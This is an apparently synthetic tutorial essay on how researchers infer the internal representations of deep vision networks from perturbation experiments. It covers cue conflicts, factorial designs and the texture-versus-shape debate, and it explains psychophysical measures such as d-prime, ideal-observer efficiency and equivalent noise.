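# Inferring the internal representations of deep networks from perturbation and noise experiments

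## What these experiments ask, and the ideas they need

Researchers use perturbation experiments to find out how a trained neural network solves its task. They change the network's input or internal state in a controlled way, record how its answers change, and compare those changes with what rival accounts of the network predict. For example, a network that recognises a walking figure in a video might use the body's shape in single frames (legs apart, one arm forward, trunk upright), or it might use how that shape changes from one frame to the next. Either method would lead the network to answer "walking" for most videos of people walking.

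Psychologists asked this question about people long before anyone could ask it about networks. In 1973 Gunnar Johansson introduced point-light displays, films in which a moving person appears only as dots at the main joints, and viewers recognised the figures quickly and reliably. *Perception of biological motion from size-invariant body representations* recounts how researchers first thought viewers did this by analysing how the dots move relative to one another, but later came to doubt it, partly because some patients with severe deficits in motion perception could still recognise the figures. Researchers still debate the roles of form and motion, and many of the methods psychologists developed for such debates also apply to networks.

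### Layers, activations and representations

A deep network is a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result, $a$, is the unit's activation for that input. The first layer works on pixel values. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the right answers score highest. The features the network depends on therefore come from training, and its builders may not know what they are, even though they can inspect every weight. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate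 Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe the decisions of such networks as still largely opaque, because each one comes from hundreds of thousands of units and millions of connections acting together.

The activations of one layer form a list of numbers that varies with the input. In that sense they describe the input, but it is harder to say what they describe about it. A common approach is to train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the figure walks to the left or to the right. If the probe succeeds, the walking direction is decodable information, meaning that someone can read it out of the activations, but the network's own answer may not depend on it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. A good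 enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

The raw pixels of a video already contain the walker's motion, so any early layer that discards little will contain it too, and when a probe finds it there we learn mostly about the video. These experiments aim to find the representation in use, meaning the internal description of the input on which the network's answer causally depends. Millière and Buckner set out three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories place on a representation: the activation pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network must be able to get the feature wrong. Ordinary probing tests only the first condition. To show influence, researchers have to intervene and see what happens to the network's answers.

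### Why ordinary accuracy does not settle the matter

A cue is a property of the input that carries information about the right answer. In everyday video, cues occur together. For example, a body in a walking posture is nearly always making a walking motion. If a posture-based rule and a motion-based rule give the same answer to every clip in the test set, they have the same accuracy, no matter how large the set is or how high the score.

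Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, tested what video networks learn when a useful motion cue appears alongside an easier one. They collected 4,583 clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws and trained networks to name the player. Some networks were given the players' full appearance, others only silhouettes or skeletons. The silhouette and skeleton networks reached competitive accuracy, so the players' bodies and movements carry enough information to identify them. The full-appearance clips contain the same movements, but the networks trained on them evidently relied on faces and jerseys. They got much worse when each player's static appearance differed between training and testing, while the silhouette and skeleton networks held up better.

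That is good evidence that a network can leave an available cue unused, but weaker evidence about form versus motion, because a silhouette also preserves the player's posture before the shot, which a single frame is enough to show.

An experiment by Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, is closer to the walking figure. They trained networks on ordinary videos of five actions (push-ups, pull-ups, swings, lunges and jumping jacks). One network received only colour frames, and another received only optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each point of the picture moves between frames. A third combined both and had a filter to suppress locally incoherent motion. In a variant of the third network, a different motion detector, called a motion-energy model, replaced the flow and the filter.

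They then tested all of these, without further training, on videos with the appearance cues removed. The noise videos came from an existing dataset, whose makers moved the pixels of a random-noise image along with the flow of the original clip. This preserves the movement, but any single frame shows almost nothing recognisable. If the background is still, the outline of the moving body can still emerge over time. The dot videos, which Kumar and Giese made themselves, disrupt that outline too. Sparse dots follow the flow, and each disappears after eight frames and reappears at a random position. Twenty-two people did the same task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 20%.

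| Observer | Ordinary video | Noise video | Dot video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour frames only | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
| Optical flow only | 76.9 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| Colour frames and flow | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| Colour frames and motion energy | 94.6 | 66.8 | 24.5 |
| People | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

The three networks that take in colour frames score within a percentage point of each other on ordinary video, so their accuracy there doesn't reveal that one of them falls to about chance when appearance cues are removed. MViTv2, a standard video network in the same comparison, scored 100% on the ordinary clips and 20.9% on the dots.

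### Comparing patterns of damage

The inference in these experiments runs as follows. Each candidate representation predicts how much performance should suffer under each of several perturbations. The experimenter applies them all and asks which candidate's predicted pattern the observed one resembles. If a network depends on what single frames show, the noise videos should ruin it. If it depends on motion between frames, it should keep much of its accuracy. The colour-only network fits the single-frame account, and this is a real finding about it, since it took in sixteen frames per clip and had the motion in front of it. (Near-chance accuracy has another possible cause, which is that the noise videos resemble nothing in the training data.)

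One perturbation is seldom enough to show what a network represents. On the dot videos alone, the motion-energy network (24.5%) looks similar to the colour-only network (19.7%), but on the noise videos their scores differ by more than forty points. The motion-energy network does use motion, but it cannot handle motion among flickering dots.

A little arithmetic shows why the choice of perturbation matters more than the amount of data. Suppose one account predicts that the network will get a proportion $p$ of the perturbed clips right, and a rival account predicts $q$. After $n$ independent clips with $k$ correct answers, the evidence for the first account over the second, as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, is

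$$k\ln\frac{p}{q} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If $p = q$, as with ordinary video, both terms are zero however many clips are used. Suppose instead that $p = 0.65$ and $q = 0.20$, roughly the gap seen on the dot videos. If the first account is true, each clip then adds about 0.48 on average, and ten clips typically give odds of about a hundred to one in its favor.

Real hypotheses rarely predict a number like 0.65. More often they predict an ordering, such as "worse on this than on that", and even the ordering can depend on details that a loose statement leaves out. For example, a network that uses motion might be expected to do much worse when a video's frames are shuffled. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, built a network that takes only optical flow as input and tested it on ten actions. Shuffling the frames lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 61.3%, still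 far above the 10% expected from guessing, partly because some of its units add up the amount of motion in each direction regardless of frame order. Without the pathway that contains those units, the network scored 93.5% on intact video and 38.0% on shuffled video. Both versions use only motion, so "it uses motion" is too vague to predict how much shuffling should hurt.

### Measuring the damage

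A single percentage at a single strength of perturbation is a crude measure. If the perturbation is too weak, every candidate survives it, and if it is too strong, none does. Psychophysicists therefore vary the strength of a stimulus in steps and plot performance against it. The resulting curve is the psychometric function. In the form that *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives, it is

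$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the stimulus level and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the proportion an observer gets right with no usable information, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ accounts for errors unrelated to the stimulus. The threshold is the stimulus level at which the curve crosses a fixed criterion. With two possible answers, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and without lapses the middle of the S lies at 75% correct, so 75% is a convenient criterion.

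The guess rate has a definite value because the task is a forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers and cannot reply "don't know". In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) applied the procedure to image classifiers, reasoning that a classifier with a thousand labels already makes a forced choice among a thousand alternatives. For each kind of object, they first searched for the view that drew the strongest correct response from the network, so that no later change could strengthen it. Then they applied a transformation, such as blur or rotation, in small steps and recorded the accuracy at each step.

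Percentages have two weaknesses. They do not compare across tasks, since 60% correct is poor with two alternatives and respectable with five. They also mix up what an observer can tell apart with how readily it gives a particular answer. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", deals with both. Suppose a network must report whether a clip contains a walker, and answers "yes" when some internal score exceeds a cut-off. The scores vary from clip to clip, around a higher average when a walker is there. d′ is the distance between the two averages in units of the standard deviation, on the assumption that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. An experimenter who cannot get at the scores can estimate it from the answers:

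$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the proportion of walker clips that get a "yes", $F$ is the proportion of other clips that wrongly get one, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A network with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 1, and so does a network with 98% hits and 85% false alarms, which answers "yes" to nearly everything. If half the clips contain walkers, the first network gets 69% of them right and the second about 57%, although both separate walkers from non-walkers equally well. A perturbation that only raises all the scores could therefore reduce the percentage correct and look like a loss of information.

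A two-alternative forced choice avoids the cut-off altogether. The experimenter presents two clips, one of which contains a walker, and takes the clip with the higher score as the network's choice. The difference between the two scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units, so the probability of choosing correctly is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a d′ of 1 this gives $\Phi(0.71)$, or about 76% correct. A d′ of 0 gives 50%, and a d′ of 2 gives about 92%. The conversion also runs backwards: *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system* uses it to turn a monkey's 82% correct into a d′ of 1.27. With performance on this scale, a researcher can also compare an observer with the ideal observer, the best possible decision rule for the task, and express the shortfall as an efficiency.

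### From human observers to networks

Psychophysics began in the nineteenth century as the measurement of thresholds, and Ernst Heinrich Weber's studies in Leipzig were among the first systematic ones. It can help infer hidden mechanisms because a precise description of behaviour rules out many ways of producing it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of locating a sound. Behavioural work in the 1930s established the importance of the tiny difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears, but not how the brain measures it. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism in which slow-conducting nerves would delay the signals and a cell's position in an array would represent the time difference. This gave anatomists and physiologists something definite to look for.

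He and colleagues recommend the same order of work for networks, and warn that researchers who skip the careful description of behaviour may assume that a network works as a person does. But a network is in some ways a far more convenient subject, because it does not tire and, with its weights frozen, does not learn during the test. Kumar and Giese had to show half of their participants the noise videos first and the other half the dot videos first, in case practice on one helped with the other. Han and colleagues assembled 62,656 test videos, and RichardWebster and colleagues ran networks on millions of images.

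A network's exact repeatability also changes the statistics. A person may give different answers to the same faint stimulus because of random variation inside the observer. A typical trained network gives the same answer every time unless its designers built in randomness, so the spread that d′ requires has to come from differences between stimuli or from noise that the experimenter adds. Results can also vary between trained copies of a network. Kumar and Giese trained each of their networks five times from different random starting points, and the flow-only network's accuracy on the dot videos had a standard deviation of almost 11 percentage points across the five copies. A conclusion about the representation in use may therefore hold for one copy and fail for another trained the same way.

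Experimenters have open access to a network's internals, which has no real counterpart in work with people. They can record every activation while the network processes a clip, then run the clip again with some of those activations overwritten to test directly whether the network's answer depends on them.

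## Stating rival hypotheses and choosing a perturbation that separates them

A cash register could add up prices using decimal numbers, binary numbers or even Roman numerals. He et al. use this example to separate what a system computes from how it represents the values it computes with. A correct total is consistent with all three representations, but a fault can produce a different error in each. Suppose the last digit of the stored total sticks at zero. A decimal register then turns 47 into 40, and a binary one turns it into 46. An experimenter who has worked out both results beforehand can identify the representation from one wrong total, instead of learning only that the register is broken.

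The same order of work applies to networks, and it is easy to get wrong, because blurring ten thousand images takes minutes and people can fit almost any result to a favourite account afterwards. The first steps are therefore done on paper:

1. Name the candidate representations, including mixtures of them and the possibility that the network uses something else.
2. Write down what each candidate predicts for each perturbation before running any of them.
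3. Choose a task that every candidate could solve on ordinary input. A candidate that could not do so is already out, and testing it further wastes effort.
4. Check that the perturbation changes only the intended cue, by measuring the other cues before and after.

In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) argue that most comparisons between networks and human vision are not designed to separate rival hypotheses. The usual benchmark shows unmanipulated images and scores how well a network predicts people's answers or brain recordings. Shape and texture occur together in such images, so a network that relies on texture can score well as a model of a visual system that relies on shape. They call for "severe" tests, which a false claim would probably fail, and supply adjustable image sets based on 30 psychological findings. A table of predictions is a simple check on severity, because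 a test cannot separate two hypotheses whose rows are identical.

### Depth in a single image

Estimating distance from one photograph is a good first case because the answer is a number and the predictions follow from geometry. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) studied four published networks on KITTI, a dataset filmed from a moving car. They began with eight cues that people can use to judge depth in a picture and set six aside by argument. For example, the images were too coarse for focus blur to help, and the distances were too short for haze to help.

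Two cues remained. A distant car looks smaller, and the point where it meets the road appears closer to the horizon. Either cue gives the distance $Z$:

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h} \qquad\qquad Z = \frac{fY}{y-y_h}$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length. The first formula divides the object's true height $H$ by its height in the image $h$, so it works only for objects whose real size the network has learned. The second uses the camera's height above the ground, $Y$, and the vertical gap in the image between the horizon $y_h$ and the object's contact point $y$. It works for any object but assumes flat ground and a known camera position.

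To separate the two, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of some images and pasted them into empty lanes in others, as if each car were up to three times as far away. At three times the distance, a car 60 pixels tall with its wheels 90 pixels below the horizon should become 20 pixels tall with its wheels 30 pixels below. They changed both size and vertical position in a control set, and only one or the other in two further sets. The table gives the relative distance each candidate predicts for a change corresponding to three times the original distance, followed by what they found.

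| Representation | Both change | Only position changes | Only size changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Apparent size | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal average of the two | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Observed in the four networks | about 3 for three, higher for one | roughly follows position | 1 |

None of the networks' distance estimates changed when only the size changed. An average with weight $w$ on position predicts $3-2w$ in the last column, so this implies that $w$ is close to 1. Size still matters slightly, since the estimates were somewhat off when only the position changed and, for the network MonoDepth, more scattered than in the control set. But a simple average does not explain these errors, because an unchanged size should pull the estimate down towards 1, and three of the four networks overestimated the distance.

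The images in which only size changed still showed a clear contact point, whose position indicated no movement. A network that used size only when it could not find the contact point would therefore have given the same results. Ruling out that hypothesis would require another set of images in which the contact point is hidden.

"Vertical position" also turned out to cover more than one hypothesis. The network might measure position from the horizon in each image, or from the picture's edge on the assumption that the camera never tilts. When the camera tilts, the road surface in the depth map should shift by the full amount if the network tracks the horizon, and not at all if it assumes a fixed camera. In unmodified images, MonoDepth's estimated horizon moved by 0.60 pixels for each pixel of true movement. The true horizon in those images varied by only about 10 pixels either way, so van Dijk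 and de Croon also cropped images at different heights to produce known shifts of up to 30 pixels. An earlier version of their paper reports a coefficient of 0.71 for this test. They had expected the network to track the horizon either fully or not at all, but both results fell in between, which is a good reason to include mixtures of hypotheses in the table from the start.

A last set of tests narrowed the cue further. With a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where the objects stood. Adding a black shadow underneath made both appear, although the fridge showed up only as high as the gap between its doors. Across 60 backgrounds, a black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10% relative to a realistic shape. A white edge with about the same contrast against the road did not. Cars in KITTI nearly always have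 a dark shadow beneath them, so the network seems to depend on the position of a dark lower edge, a more specific cue than any on the original list.

The experiments do not show why the networks ended up this way. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest either too little variety in the training images or a property of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and so handle a shifted object better than a resized one. Testing a network with a different design is therefore more useful than testing a fifth convolutional one. The blog post *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* reruns the experiments on DPT, a transformer-based network that combines information from distant parts of the image early on. A difference in results could be attributed to the design only if the networks had matched training data.

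### Kinds of perturbation

Pasting in cars put two cues in conflict, and cropping the images jittered one cue but kept it in view. Other experiments remove or scramble a cue. Researchers can use these methods to answer different questions.

| Perturbation | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Convert a colour photograph to greyscale | Whether the network needs the cue when the others are present | Another cue may have stood in for the missing one |
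| Scrambling | Cut an image into tiles and shuffle them | Whether the network needs the arrangement of parts larger than a tile | The tile borders add edges of their own |
| Jitter | Shift the horizon slightly from image to image | How steeply the answer follows the cue | What the network does when the cue is missing |
| Cue conflict | Give a cat's outline an elephant's skin | Which cue decides the answer at those strengths | How much the losing cue counted |

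Cue suppression includes removing a cue, scrambling it (for example, by shuffling a video's frames), or weakening it, as blurring does to fine texture. With any of these methods, accuracy may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data. A cue conflict partly guards against this problem, because a network that relies on texture will name the texture's category, while one that has simply failed will tend to give answers that match neither cue.

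### What a single result can hide

Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes and can do so using either texture or shape alone. Removing just one of these cues doesn't lower its accuracy, because it can use the other. An experimenter who tests each removal separately may therefore conclude that the network depends on neither cue. A two-by-two factorial design avoids this mistake by testing every combination of the two cues being present or absent. If accuracy is 95% on ordinary images and 10% from guessing, idealised networks would score as follows.

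| What the network uses | Both present | No texture | No shape | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only | 95 | 10 | 95 | 10 |
| Shape only | 95 | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Either one | 95 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| Both together | 95 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Some third cue | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Only the last column separates a network that uses either cue from one that uses, say, the background. A useful summary is the interaction, which compares the cost of losing texture when shape is present with its cost when shape is absent:

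$$I = (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{no texture}}) - (A_{\text{no shape}} - A_{\text{neither}})$$

This is $0 - 85 = -85$ for the network that can use either cue and $85 - 0 = +85$ for the one that needs both together. The other three give zero but can be told apart by their separate columns. The fourth condition needs the most care in practice, because an image with both cues removed is the least like the training images.

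Even in this design, high accuracy can hide a dependence. Suppose a network in a two-alternative forced choice adds up evidence from two independent cues, each of which supports a d′ of 3 alone. Together they support a d′ of $3\sqrt{2}$, or 4.2. If removing a cue removes its random variation as well as its signal, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98.3%, which is easy to miss. With weaker stimuli, where each cue supports a d′ of 1, the same loss lowers accuracy from 84% to 76%. It is therefore better to run the factorial test with stimuli difficult enough that losing a cue clearly lowers accuracy.

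Cue conflicts can also mislead because the share of texture choices doesn't measure how much weight a network gives to texture. Suppose a network weights texture by 0.6 and shape by 0.4, and both cues have a strength of 1. Given an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, it scores "elephant" at 0.6 and "cat" at 0.4, so it answers "elephant" on every trial of this kind. The share of texture choices is 100%, although shape contributes 40% of the weight. A network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the same choices.

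If the cue strengths vary independently from image to image, with standard deviation $\sigma$ around 1, the share of texture choices becomes

$$P(\text{texture}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6-0.4}{\sigma\sqrt{0.6^2+0.4^2}}\right)$$

This gives 82% when $\sigma$ is 0.3 and 61% when $\sigma$ is 1, so the share depends on the images as well as on the network. It also depends on the average strengths of shape and texture in the images. A network that gives shape a weight of 0.6 and texture a weight of 0.4 will still choose texture if the images carry twice as much texture as shape, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which exceeds 0.6.

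To recover the weights, the experimenter can strengthen the losing cue until the choices split evenly. For the first network, this happens when shape is 1.5 times as strong as texture, which gives the weight ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. The method requires measuring both cues on a common scale, such as the d′ each supports alone.

The same network would give a different result in a suppression test. With texture removed, "cat" still scores 0.4 and every other class scores zero. In a pure texture image, the texture's class still scores 0.6. The network would pass both tests perfectly and appear to depend on neither cue, whereas in the conflict test it appeared to depend entirely on texture.

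### Texture or shape

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether convolutional image classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape, and the two sides used different kinds of perturbation. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings, but this could have come from the missing texture or from how little such pictures resemble photographs. They therefore used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture indicated different categories. They used only object and texture images that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that either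 cue was usable alone. They showed the resulting 1,280 conflict images, in 16 categories, to the networks and to ten people.

Among answers that matched one of the cues, people chose the shape's category 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and both people and networks found a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise.

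Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs that they had each repainted in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The network's share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture could therefore learn to prefer shape, so its texture preference came largely from the training images. A later retest of 52 networks, which Wichmann and Geirhos review, also found a texture preference. Some newer networks chose shape more often, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, but they still chose texture more often than people did.

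Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images. The transferred "texture" included colour and bits of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

They suppressed individual cues instead of putting cues in conflict. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 images from 16 categories, and chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. They shuffled the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and those of a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, reduced texture, and greyscale conversion removed colour. Each person saw only one version of any given image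 and answered by clicking a category name. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
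| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape impaired recognition the most for every observer, including people. Burgert and colleagues conclude from this that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, though better training can reduce this reliance. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions include zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which have distinctive textures, as expected if the method measures what it should. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy under the texture filter, so the method can also detect reliance on texture where that is plausible.

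The two treatments differed in strength, which weakens the comparison and does not show in the accuracy table. By Burgert and colleagues' indices, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture in place, while 6 × 6 shuffling left 18% of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy from shuffling therefore does not prove that the network relies more on shape. Stronger smoothing would not have fixed this cleanly, because a box blur that cut texture to 19% also cut shape to 36%. Their texture index for shuffled images is 1.00, but they cap it at 1, so it could not have registered extra fine detail from the tile borders.

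They tested the borders directly by drawing the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone lowered the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.54, and full shuffling lowered it to 0.07. Shuffling clearly has an effect beyond that of the lines, but a good part of the drop comes from lines unrelated to the object's shape.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics, so a picture filled with bottles is a bottle texture, even though every bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would class much of that outline as local shape. The basic ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when nine large image tiles are shuffled, but its accuracy collapses when the tiles are half as wide. This fits both the original claim that local structure matters more to such networks than global shape and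 the newer claim that this local structure includes contours as well as surface patterns.

The rest of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. A conflict test measures which cue prevails at the strengths style transfer produces, while a suppression test measures how well the remaining cues make up for a loss. The 0.6-and-0.4 network shows that the two results can differ without either being wrong. The conflict results are therefore good evidence about which cue determines ResNet-50's output on style-transfer images, but poor evidence that it needs texture on ordinary ones.

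Burgert and colleagues also ran part of a factorial design. They suppressed the cues in pairs for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and found that accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture and close to zero with only colour. This makes it harder to argue that texture had been substituting for shape, although the unequal strength of the treatments also affects the paired results. A sharper test would reduce texture and local shape by equal amounts, separately and together, and then set them in conflict at several relative strengths on the same images.

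## Measuring thresholds, internal noise and efficiency

Tile shuffling and smoothing have no common unit, so the texture experiments could not match them in strength. Random noise is easier to control because the experimenter knows its exact statistics. For simple tasks, the experimenter can also calculate the best performance any observer could reach with the noisy stimulus. An observer may answer wrongly because the stimulus contains too little information or because the observer fails to use the information available. Comparing the observer's performance with the best possible performance shows how much of the error comes from failing to use that information.

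### Running a noise experiment

The experimenter first chooses which property of the stimulus to make random. Many studies add a random number to the brightness of each pixel, but pixel noise can miss the property that matters to the task. In *The equivalent internal orientation and position noise for contour integration*, people had to find a contour made of separate small patches. Randomly varying the patches' orientation and position interfered with this, but randomly varying their contrast did not. In *Joints and their relations as critical features in action discrimination*, van Boxtel and Lu (2015) asked people whether a point-light figure was walking or running, and gave each of its 13 joints its own random mixture of the two movements. Thirteen numbers described the noise on each trial, compared with thousands for pixel noise. An experimenter could also add noise to a figure's joint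 positions in one condition and to the timing of its movements in another.

The next choice is the noise's spectrum, or how its power is divided between coarse and fine detail. White noise has equal power at every spatial frequency and varies independently at each pixel, which simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't disturb all units equally. In *Perception of visual noise patterns depends on correlations produced in V1*, Nie, Montoya and colleagues (2026) fed fine-grained, spatially independent noise into a simulation of the primary visual cortex. Units that took in a small region of the image responded most, since random variations tend to cancel over a larger region. A network that relies on fine detail may therefore fail in white noise sooner than one that relies on coarse shape. Repeating the test with noise limited to coarse or fine scales would check this.

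Two quantities describe the stimulus. If the signal changes the contrast of pixel $i$ by $s_i$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in the same units, and each pixel has area $A$, then the signal energy $E$ and the noise level $N$ are

$$E = A\sum_i s_i^2 \qquad\qquad N = A\sigma^2$$

The noise level $N$ depends on pixel area as well as standard deviation, so it can't be calculated from the standard deviation alone. Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, used noise with the same standard deviation in single pixels and in blocks of three by three, and $N$ was nine times as high for the blocks. Strong noise also pushes some pixel values outside their limited range. Software then clips these values, which makes the noise weaker than intended and no longer Gaussian.

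After choosing the type of noise, the experimenter fixes its level, tests a range of signal strengths and fits the psychometric function. The threshold is the signal energy at which the fitted function reaches the criterion. The experimenter repeats this at several noise levels, including zero. Tjan and colleagues had to limit the number of trials because they tested people. They first used a staircase, which lowers the contrast after three correct answers and raises it after an error, and then ran 600 trials at fixed contrasts near the estimated threshold. With a network, the experimenter can test every combination of signal strength and noise level, using thousands of fresh noise samples for each.

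Response bias can distort a measured threshold. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) describes a test in which three image classifiers and a group of people named objects in noisy photographs. Moderate noise lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 90% to 44%, but people's only from 81% to 75%. At much higher noise levels, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" to every picture, so thresholds measured separately for each category would have made bottles look immune to noise. Using d′ or a two-alternative forced choice avoids this mistake.

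Every threshold also needs an error bar. Suppose that d′ is proportional to the signal's contrast and that the threshold is the contrast at which d′ is 1, or 76% correct in a two-alternative forced choice. Near that point, a 1% change in contrast changes accuracy by only about 0.22 percentage points. After 600 trials, accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the contrast threshold is uncertain by about 8%. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast, so the energy threshold is uncertain by about 16%. If the slope of the curve is also unknown, refitting the curve to many random resamples of the trials gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. Running 60,000 trials is easy with a network and would cut the 16% to 1.6%, but it would not reduce the differences between separately trained copies, which need their own error bar.

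### The ideal observer and efficiency

Suppose an observer must decide whether an image $g$ contains a signal. The ideal observer compares how probable that exact image is with the signal present ($H_1$) and with it absent ($H_0$):

$$\Lambda(g) = \frac{p(g \mid H_1)}{p(g \mid H_0)}$$

The ideal observer answers "yes" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off, and no other rule achieves more hits at the same rate of false alarms.

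For a known signal in white Gaussian noise, the rule is simple. With $g_i$ measured from the plain background, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln\Lambda(g) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_i s_i g_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i^2\right)$$

Only the first sum depends on the image, so the ideal observer multiplies the image by a copy of the signal, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. That sum averages $\sum s_i^2$ when the signal is present and zero when it is absent, with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\sum s_i^2}$ in both cases. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives d′, and squaring it gives

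$$d'^2_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{E}{N}$$

If a target object can appear in several views, the ideal observer calculates a likelihood for each view, weights it by how often that view occurs, and adds the results for each object.

Efficiency compares an observer with this limit on the same task:

$$\eta = \left(\frac{d'_{\text{observer}}}{d'_{\text{ideal}}}\right)^2$$

Efficiency is the square of the observer's d′ divided by the ideal observer's, so an observer with a d′ of 1 where the ideal observer has a d′ of 2 is 25% efficient. The ratio is squared to compare amounts of information, because d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent samples. Tjan and colleagues show that an observer with an efficiency of 10% therefore does as well as an ideal observer that uses a random 10% of the pixels. Because $d'^2$ is proportional to energy for the ideal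 observer, researchers often calculate efficiency as the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the observer's, at the same noise level and criterion. The two calculations agree if the observer's d′ is also proportional to contrast.

### Equivalent noise

An observer may be inefficient because it adds its own noise or because it wastes information. The equivalent-noise method separates these causes by measuring how the threshold rises with external noise. Engineers first used the method on electronic amplifiers, as *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans* (2017) notes.

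Suppose the observer's internal noise has the same effect as extra noise of level $N_{eq}$ in the stimulus. Independent sources of noise add their variances, so the observer works against a total of $N + N_{eq}$. The ideal observer's threshold energy is proportional to the noise, with a slope $k_{\text{ideal}}$ equal to the squared criterion d′ in the known-signal task. An observer that uses only a fraction $\eta_s$ of the samples needs $1/\eta_s$ times as much energy. Together these give

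$$E = k(N + N_{eq}), \qquad k = \frac{k_{\text{ideal}}}{\eta_s}$$

Threshold energy plotted against external noise is therefore a straight line. Its slope measures wasted information, and extending the line to zero energy, at $N = -N_{eq}$, gives the internal noise.

Suppose an observer's threshold energy is 2 with no external noise and 6 at $N = 4$. The slope is $k = (6-2)/4 = 1$, and the equivalent internal noise is $N_{eq} = 2/k = 2$. If the ideal observer's slope is 0.25, the efficiency with internal noise factored out is $0.25/1$, or 25%. The plain ratio of threshold energies is lower. At $N = 4$, the ideal observer needs an energy of 1 and this observer needs 6, so the ratio is 17%. At $N = 100$, they need 25 and 102, and the ratio rises to 24.5% because the external noise is much larger than the internal noise.

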